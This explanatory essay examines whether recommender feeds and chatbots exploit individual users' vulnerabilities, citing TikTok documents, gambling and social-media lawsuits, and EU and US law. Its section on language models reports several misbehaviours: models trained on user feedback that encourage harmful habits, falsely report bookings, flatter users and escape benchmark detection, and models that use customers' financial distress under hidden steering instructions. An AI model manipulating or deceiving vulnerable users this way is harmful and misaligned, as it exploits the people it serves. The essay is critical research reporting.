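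ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that, according to Kentucky's complaint, internal TikTok presentations about keeping users referred to a "habit moment", which occurs when someone watches at least 260 videos in the first week of having an account. Kentucky's lawyers calculated that this could take less than 35 minutes, because some videos last only 8 seconds. Dawn reports that the complaint also describes such a user as likely to be addicted, which is a much stronger claim than "habit". TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. A state judge ordered the documents removed from the public record. None of these reports describes a court finding about the figure.

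Even if the figure is accurate, it may be only a correlation. People who already love short videos will watch more of them in their first week and also stay longer, so the threshold could predict who stays without causing anyone to stay. To show that viewing creates the habit, TikTok would have had to randomly vary how much new users watched, as the bonus treatment did. The threshold is also low, given that a typical user of the app Luo and colleagues studied receives more than 260 videos a day.

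A single threshold for all new users isn't evidence that TikTok learned individual weaknesses. But TikTok had time to learn them before users reached the threshold, since the feeds in Baumann and colleagues' audit adapted after 66 to 140 videos on average.

TikTok has said it tested ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting or sadness, which may be harmless one at a time but not together. Tubefilter (2026) reports that the company left about 15 million users without this protection, as a control group, and didn't tell the public. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old whose account received repetitive recommendations about suicide. If the report is right, TikTok knew there was a risk that its feed would produce such clusters for particular people. That wouldn't show that the company wanted the clusters or that they increased engagement.

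### Sky Bet and a problem gambler

In the English case closest to Tom's, a man known in court as RTM sued Sky Betting and Gaming, the company behind Sky Bet, over his gambling with it between 2017 and 2019. The company had placed cookies on his devices or browser, processed his data and sent him targeted marketing. He alleged that it had done so unlawfully and that this had made him gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have.

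In January 2025, the High Court ruled in RTM's favour. Computer Weekly's *High Court* quotes the word "parasitic" from the ruling's criticism of the company. The judge decided the case on consent. RTM's deliberate actions had indicated agreement, but the judge held that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely, so his consent didn't count and all the company's activities were unlawful.

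That ruling no longer stands. In April 2026 the Court of Appeal held that the test of consent is objective, according to the official summary of *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026). A company has to show that a person clearly signalled agreement and that the signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what was in the person's mind. Neither the person's vulnerability nor the company's knowledge that a customer is a problem gambler is relevant to the test.

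The Court of Appeal also held that the trial judge wasn't entitled to find that the company had used cookies to send RTM personalized marketing, and that she was wrong to treat its profiling as necessarily unlawful. It sent the case back to the High Court (SBC News, *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court*, 2026).

RTM's claim is unusual because he blames what the company learned about him in particular. But the courts have so far ruled on whether he agreed to the profiling, and no finding now stands that the profiling identified his weakness or influenced him through it. The case also concerns marketing messages rather than a feed.

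### The addiction trials

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in how they designed their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The case was the first of thousands of social media addiction cases to reach trial. The plaintiff, a young woman known as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

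The next large case began in a federal court in Oakland in August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states to try claims that Meta had broken their consumer protection laws (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). The states alleged, among other things, that Meta had designed its apps to keep minors hooked and had illegally collected children's data. A jury was to advise the judge, who would make the final decision. She approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and the 29 states before the month ended (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

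A second Los Angeles trial also ended in settlements. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* reports that the plaintiffs blamed features such as endless scrolling. Meta settled on 30 October, during jury selection, and Snapchat's owner, Snap, settled on 2 November. CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* reports that Google's owner, Alphabet, and TikTok had also resolved the allegations against them. According to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026), the two teenagers who sued Snap said its design had caused their depression, anxiety and eating disorders, but because the companies settled, no jury ruled on that claim.

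All three American cases mainly blamed the design of the products, which is much the same for every user. A jury that finds a platform's design negligent may be thinking of its recommender as well as its endless scroll, but reports of the K.G.M. verdict don't mention any finding about what the recommenders had learned about her. The eating disorder claims might have tested the role of what recommenders learn about a user, since the posts a feed shows a particular teenager could matter more to an eating disorder than how the feed scrolls.

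Allcott and colleagues propose distinguishing an addictive feature from a merely engaging one by asking whether users would choose to have it if they decided in advance. That test suits autoplay, because a company can offer everyone the choice and count the answers. It is harder to show that a recommender exploited one person. To show this, K.G.M. would have needed the platform's predictions about her, the videos it recommended as a result, and some evidence of what it would have recommended without any data about her.

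## Language models that learn to target vulnerable users

A feed has to infer from Tom's viewing that he used to gamble, but he might tell a chatbot so in his first message. Chatbots are therefore a good way to test whether a system needs repeated contact with a person before it can exploit their vulnerability.

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a company can train on these ratings much as a video platform trains on watch time. The company logs conversations, adjusts the model's shared parameters to make well-rated answers more likely, releases the new version, and collects ratings on its conversations for the next round of training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that recommenders are trained the same way, with real or simulated users. Unlike a video feed, which can only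 pick from existing videos, a chatbot writes a new answer for the person who asked.

### Training on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They then repeated four steps:

1. **Talk.** The model answers thousands of simulated users, in conversations of one or two turns.
2. **Rate.** A second language model plays the user and scores the answers from 1 to 10.
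3. **Select.** The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. **Retrain.** Training makes answers like the first group's more likely and answers like the second group's less likely.

They did this in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted by a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
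| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | To report a successful booking, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

At first, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that a harmful answer could earn a better rating from them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called her plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

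### When only 2% of users are gameable

Many people would give a therapist a poor rating for encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with a mix of users. Some rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

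A 2% minority barely affects the average result of an A/B test, but a chatbot can give each person a different answer. If it can tell gameable users from the others, it can encourage them without doing worse with everyone else. In a summary of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers report that gameable users got almost the same amount of harmful behaviour whatever their share of the population. They argue that the number of gameable examples matters, not their share.

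Standard tests of toxic language and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) did not detect the change. After training with 2% gameable users, the model scored the same as before, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful answers.

Adding safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped. But in the booking setting, the trained model stopped reporting false bookings and learned to talk people out of booking instead.

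### Recognizing someone within one conversation

The therapy model had an unrealistically clear cue to which users were gameable. Each user's message came with background notes on age, job, history and character traits. The traits suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Real users' messages don't come with such notes, and a gullible person won't always reward bad advice.

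Williams and colleagues ran four further tests with different cues. Half the users in these tests were gameable.

| What set gameable users apart | Result |
|---|---|
| A liking for red instead of blue, in the notes | The model learned faster than with the original traits |
| Fairly clear hints in the message, without notes | The model learned faster than with the original traits |
| Faint hints in the message, without notes | The model struggled after one message but not after two |
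| Nothing until the user replied | 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and 20% of those with others |

The last test is the most realistic, because the model could identify people only from how they responded. It still made many mistakes, which would matter more if gameable users were rare. If only 20 of 1,000 users were gameable, the model would, at the same error rates, have 15 harmful conversations with gameable users and 196 with others. Poor ratings from the others would then teach the model to be more cautious.

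Suppose a harmful answer gains as much reward with a gameable user as it loses with anyone else. It raises expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When half of users are gameable, any evidence that this user is gameable is enough. When 2% are, the odds start at 1 to 49, so a gameable user must be more than 49 times as likely as another user to write what this user wrote. The experiments show that a model can target a 2% minority from explicit notes and a much larger group from conversation alone, but not that it can target a 2% minority from conversation alone.

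The results show that a model can exploit a person without having any history with that person. The model learned its policy from thousands of users and recognized each new one within a single conversation, without further training. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary worked the same way. In effect, the language model learned that there were two latent types of user and how to tell them apart.

All of these experiments used simulated users, and a language model decided what they rewarded. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users give such feedback. They also tried optimizing over conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much.

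Some models exploit vulnerable people without any training on their feedback. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden instructions to steer customers towards an option the models wouldn't otherwise recommend. In one example, an airline customer says money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but when given it, the model used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

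Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or lack of money in this way. To measure how much the vulnerability mattered, the researchers compared each message with one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." In nine models with downloadable weights, the instruction increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those without money worries. The difference for anxious customers was 6.7 points. The models exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than customers who said they knew a lot. GPT-6.1 Sol almost never followed the instruction. The customers' messages were written for the experiment, so these figures don't show whether the models' replies would have worked on real customers.

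### What memory adds

Many chatbots can keep notes about a person between conversations. These notes could let a chatbot recognize Tom as a former gambler even when he was asking for a recipe. They could also let it combine faint hints from several conversations. If each conversation tripled the odds that Tom was gameable, four conversations would raise those odds from 1:49 to 81:49, making it more likely than not. If the notes also recorded how he responded to different answers, the system could start to learn which answers work on him in particular.

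Studies of chatbot memory have mostly measured sycophancy rather than exploitation. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then compared several models' personal advice with and without a memory profile based on a student's chats. The profiles increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after artificial conversations that contained nothing about the student, so some of the increase with context does not depend on information about the user.

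Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often 14 models went along with claims they should have challenged. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the simulated user raised the rate by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long technical conversation separated the user's own profile from the question, the increase was only 2.42 points.

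### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says memory sometimes made the effects worse, though it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

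OpenAI's automated tests of the update had generally looked good, and the small group of users in its A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company relied on the users' response and released the update. None of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

The incident shows that training on ratings from real users can contribute to harmful behaviour that A/B tests miss. It is not evidence of targeting, because OpenAI describes a general change in the model and doesn't say whether vulnerable users got different answers than other users did.

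### What real users reward

Targeting also requires that some real people reward answers that are bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They checked for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make value judgments for them or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which is a sixth of the 2% in the simulation but still more than 3,000 per million conversations.

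In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up than the baseline, although people who rate conversations may not be typical users. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them and made comments such as "it wasn't me". These cases come close to the definition of a vulnerability.

Most people's preference for agreement seems weaker. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human choices between chatbot answers. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In another dataset, from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference was for agreement with true claims, but in Chatbot Arena it was strong for mistaken claims about morality or relationships,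 where the gap reached 23.4 percentage points. A weak average preference doesn't rule out targeting, which requires only a recognizable minority of users who reward bad answers.

Meta has optimized chatbots for engagement more directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much users engaged with them. These measures don't show whether people were glad of the extra time.

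Nie and colleagues based the main reward on trained annotators' comparisons of answers. They also built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but decided not to use them directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. One reason was that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, so a chatbot could raise its predicted rating by flattering them. The researchers used the predictions only to help choose examples for another stage of training.

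### Does tailoring make chatbots more persuasive?

Knowing more about someone might be expected to make a chatbot much better at influencing them. The largest experiments suggest otherwise. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. They tried three kinds of personalization:

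- telling the model the person's opinion and reasons
- training it on conversations that included such information along with demographic details
- using a second model, trained on how people's opinions had changed, to pick the answer likeliest to persuade that person

On average, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no personalization method added more than 1 point. Instructing the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

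Smaller studies have had mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals for donations raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both experiments. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 out-argued human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. It also cites large studies that found little benefit from tailoring.

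Hackenburg and colleagues' result is strong evidence that a few personal facts don make a chatbot far more persuasive to the average person, but it is weaker evidence about vulnerability. An average gain of 0.43 points could include a large effect on a small minority, and changing someone's view of a policy differs from encouraging a gambler who already wants to bet. The models without personal information could also adapt to what people wrote during the conversation, so the experiment measured only what the extra information added. None of the three methods used a record of what had worked on the same person before, as a feed does.

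## Which restrictions would interrupt the learning

To exploit Tom's weakness for betting clips, a recommender uses his record, other people's records and opportunities to try new videos on him. It also needs a reward that rises when he keeps watching. Fast updates let it react within an evening, and a long horizon lets it plan to change him. A restriction could remove any one of these.

| What the restriction removes | What it prevents | What remains possible |
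|---|---|---|
| The user's history | Choosing videos to suit one person's weakness | Exploits that work on most people, such as autoplay |
| Other users' data | Recognizing Tom's type within a few dozen videos | Learning his strong reactions from scratch within days |
| Exploration | Finding new weaknesses by trial | Using weaknesses that past data already predicts |
| Fast updating | Exploiting a mood that lasts an hour | Exploiting a weakness that lasts for months |
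| A long horizon | Planning to change people for later reward | Showing whatever holds them now, and changing them unintentionally |
| The engagement reward | Gaining from viewing that people regret | Exploiting flaws in whatever measure replaces it |

### Deleting a history, or never using one

TikTok users can refresh their For You feed, one of several controls that Kaplan and colleagues list. The app then treats them much like new users. A refresh empties Tom's record, h, but doesn't change the shared parameters, θ, which still reflect the behaviour of millions of other people.

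With 20 known types, the system needs about 40 well-chosen responses to identify Tom as a former gambler again. At the pace of the short-video app that Luo and colleagues studied, he would give those responses in 11 minutes. In Baumann and colleagues' TikTok audit, feeds adapted after an average of 66 to 140 videos, which would take 18 to 38 minutes at the same pace. If Tom refreshed his feed every morning, he would be anonymous for about 40 of his 400 daily videos, so he would have to refresh it ten times a day to stay anonymous.

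Deleting a user's record has a longer-lasting effect when nobody else shares the weakness, as with the bereaved mother's weakness for videos filmed near one hospital. Deleting her record would remove everything the system had learned about it.

In a feed that never uses personal history, Tom's reactions can't change what he sees next. At the rates in Kaplan and colleagues' audit, 400 videos a day would include 178 betting clips for an account that watches them and 6 for one that skips everything. The lower figure is only a rough guide to what Tom would see, since it comes from TikTok's ordinary personalized feed. He might still watch all 6 clips, but the feed wouldn't show him more because he did. Autoplay would affect him as much as before, and a feed ranked by popularity could still fill with betting clips on the day of a cup final.

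### What people lose without personalization

Chronological and random feeds cut the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, and on the Indian platform that Kalra studied, by 10% to 35%. People may have been glad to lose some of that time, but TikTok users with a less personalized feed reported less enjoyment. The chronological and random feeds also showed some people more untrustworthy or abusive posts.

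People with unusual tastes probably lose the most, since a feed designed for everyone suits them least. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) shows mathematically that limiting exploration can harm them too. The recommender in the paper has only part of the table of users and items, and keeps only the strongest patterns when it fills in the rest. If most people like popular items and a minority likes niche ones, the minority's pattern is the weakest and can disappear, so the recommender gives the minority popular items. In a test on data from the book site Goodreads, a recommender mostly suggested popular books to readers who would have preferred niche ones.

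The same limit could also keep a recommender from discovering a vulnerability that few users share. A recommender that explores too little to find people who love model railways might also fail to find former gamblers. But a large platform already has years of data on former gamblers, so a ban on exploration would mainly protect people whose weaknesses the platform hasn't yet discovered.

### Slower and more isolated systems

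If the system couldn't use other users' data, it would need about 1,200 trials to test 20 kinds of video on Tom, which would take three days at 400 videos a day. It could detect a reaction as strong as the one he has to betting clips much sooner. This restriction would therefore protect light users and people with weak or rare susceptibilities more than it would protect Tom.

Slower updating protects people from exploits that depend on a passing state. If the system updated Tom's record only overnight, a bad mood on Tuesday evening couldn't affect his feed until Wednesday. But his weakness for betting would last, so the delay would postpone its exploitation by a day at most. Slower updating would also make the feed worse at following harmless interests, as happened when the German news site's algorithm lost access to new personal data.

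A shorter horizon removes the incentive for a recommender to plan user tampering. It doesn't affect ordinary exploits, which increase engagement immediately, and a company that compares recommenders in A/B tests can still select ones that change their users. A shorter horizon can also make a feed worse for the user, as in the earlier example, where only the system that looked ahead avoided showing Dana the weight-loss video. Penalties on preference shift would let a recommender keep a long horizon while discouraging it from changing users' preferences.

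### Changing the reward

If the reward depended on whether people thought their time was well spent, Tom's regretted evenings would count against betting clips. But people answer surveys far less often than they watch videos. Suppose Tom regrets 60% of evenings with betting clips and 20% of other evenings. Detecting that difference would take about 20 answers for each kind of evening, according to the earlier sample-size formula. At one question a day, that is 40 days, during which he would receive 16,000 videos. A platform would have to predict his answers from other people's, and most people who watch betting clips may not regret it.

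Some evidence suggests that ranking by users' stated preferences produces different feeds. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users to rate tweets from their own timelines. Of the political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in a chronological timeline. Users didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose. Ranking by their stated preferences reduced angry and hostile content, but it may also have shown users less from the other political side.

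Explicit ratings can create a new weakness to exploit. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits because a small minority of simulated users rated such encouragement highly. A better reward would have to be based on what people want after thinking it over, which may differ from what they approve of at the time.

In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) object that designers normally choose the goals and involve users mainly as test subjects. They propose that users help set the goals and decide how to evaluate the result. The goals and evaluation could then cover harms that engagement metrics leave out, such as lost sleep, but a group of users could still overlook a problem that affects only a few people.

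Tom could also state a preference that his later behaviour doesn't override. TikTok's keyword filters work this way, although they miss clips that don't contain the chosen words. Later viewing can override the "Not Interested" button. In a third of Kaplan and colleagues' runs, the topic returned once the account started watching it again.

### Time limits

Time limits reduce the harm an exploit can do, but they hardly slow the learning. An hour a day on the app that Luo and colleagues studied is about 220 videos, several times as many as a system needs to recognize Tom's type.

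Limits reduce use less when people can easily ignore them. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, limits that most participants couldn't immediately override reduced use by 16%. TikTok's prompt for teenagers to stop after an hour reduced their average use only from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to court documents that OPB reported. Participants in the experiment also chose their own limits, so the two groups may have differed in how much they wanted to cut down.

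### European rules already in force

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests or behaviour. The largest platforms are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

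Under this rule, the alternative feed can't use what the platform has inferred about Tom, so it can't exploit the vulnerabilities the platform has learned he has. But he has to choose that feed, and people with a compulsion may find that hardest to do. The rule also leaves autoplay and endless scrolling in place.

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. In February 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to do this for infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its personalized recommender. According to the Commission's announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. The Commission considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It wants TikTok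 to introduce effective breaks, phase out features such as infinite scroll and adapt its recommender.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. The maximum fine is 6% of the global turnover of its parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if sales reached the $186 billion ByteDance reportedly hoped for in 2025.

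The Commission made similar preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook in July. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", according to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), which describes the legal basis as contestable. Changing the recommender's objective could affect how it exploits vulnerabilities specific to individual users, as well as those all users share, depending on what replaces engagement.

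A second finding against TikTok, in November, more directly concerns what a feed learns about each person. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which interacting with a type of content brings more of it. The Commission is concerned about repeated exposure to videos about subjects like sadness, isolation and body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. The case is about whether TikTok adequately assessed and reduced this risk, so the Commission doesn't have to show that the company identified anyone's vulnerability.

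Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that lasting reform needs binding design rules. All three findings are preliminary, so the companies can still contest them.

The Commission has also issued non-binding guidelines on minors under Article 28 of the DSA. According to KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, the guidelines distinguish between implicit signals, such as scrolling, and explicit ones, such as survey answers, and recommend that users' feedback have a "lasting impact" on their feeds.

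A ban in the EU's AI Act seems to fit Tom's case more closely. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's or group's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. That distortion can be either the system's aim or its effect, so a company can break the ban without intending to exploit anyone.

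The ban can therefore cover an exploit that a recommender learned from one person's behaviour, but only if the vulnerability is on the list. A history of gambling isn't, though a lawyer might argue that a gambling disorder is a disability or that heavy debts are an economic situation. An evening of regretted viewing probably wouldn't count as significant harm.

### Two European proposals

Two proposals from autumn 2026 would go further. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), they are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on them before they can become law.

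The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November, would update consumer law. It would let users switch off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or that the company could reasonably foresee would encourage it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Switching off autoplay would help Tom, but the system would keep learning about him unless he could also switch off personalized ranking. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users.

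The Digital Fairness Act's definition of vulnerability may matter more for the exploitation of individual users. Current consumer law refers to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The new test would include "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) adds that continuing to use a service would count as a consumer's decision. A regulator might therefore argue that a feed had unfairly kept a recovering gambler watching, even if it would not have affected most people.

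The proposal is narrower on advertising. It would ban profiling-based advertisements that target minors or use sensitive data such as health information. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the advertising article doesn't include it. A betting company could still use Tom's viewing history to target him if that history didn't count as sensitive data and no other rule prevented it.

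The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would prohibit social media designs that encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, such as endless feeds without meaningful breaks (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The design rules would apply unless the provider had established that a user was over 18, so they would also protect adults who hadn't proved their age.

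Children aged 13 and 14 could have only supervised accounts, with a limit of one hour a day that parents could shorten but not extend. According to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, some video platforms could offer younger children a protected service with recommendations switched off. Of these measures, only switching off recommendations would fully prevent a feed from adapting to an individual child.

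### American laws and free expression

New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. Both laws define such a feed mainly as one that selects or ranks posts using information associated with the user or the user's device, with exceptions for things such as posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. The K.G.M. verdict mainly concerned product design, but these laws restrict the use of the personal history that a recommender needs to exploit an individual's vulnerabilities. A compliant feed could still scroll endlessly, and neither law protects Tom, who is an adult.

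New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes its rules, which she proposed in September 2025. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law on free-speech grounds. In September 2025, a federal appeals court left most of it enforceable but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. The court said whether a personalized feed is expressive depends on how each platform's algorithm works, so NetChoice couldn't bring that claim for all its members. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own lawsuits that November.

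The companies argue that choosing and ordering posts is a form of expression, like editing a newspaper, and that users have a right to receive the result. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court gave considerable support to the first argument for feeds that apply a platform's own content standards, but it expressly did not decide on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Real feeds often combine content standards with responses to behaviour. A ranking formula may penalize clickbait, which is an editorial judgment, and also predict that Tom will finish a betting clip, which is not obviously an opinion about betting.

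A law that removes personal history regardless of subject is easier to defend as neutral than one that restricts particular topics. But it is less precise, because it would take railway videos away from the woman who loves them as well as betting clips away from Tom. Restricting only certain topics would spare her, but it could limit useful speech. For example, TikTok could respond to the Commission's November finding by showing everyone fewer videos about mental health, but such a policy might have withheld the videos that led Amy Russell to seek an ADHD diagnosis.

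*Personalization and Youth Online* (2026), a report from the privacy think tank FPF, concludes that no single measure addresses all the risks of personalization and that each has drawbacks. For an adult like Tom, a feed that doesn't profile him, combined with limits he can't easily override, would address both the exploit specific to him and those that work on everyone. He would lose good recommendations along with the betting clips, and he would have to choose these restrictions before the next clip appeared.
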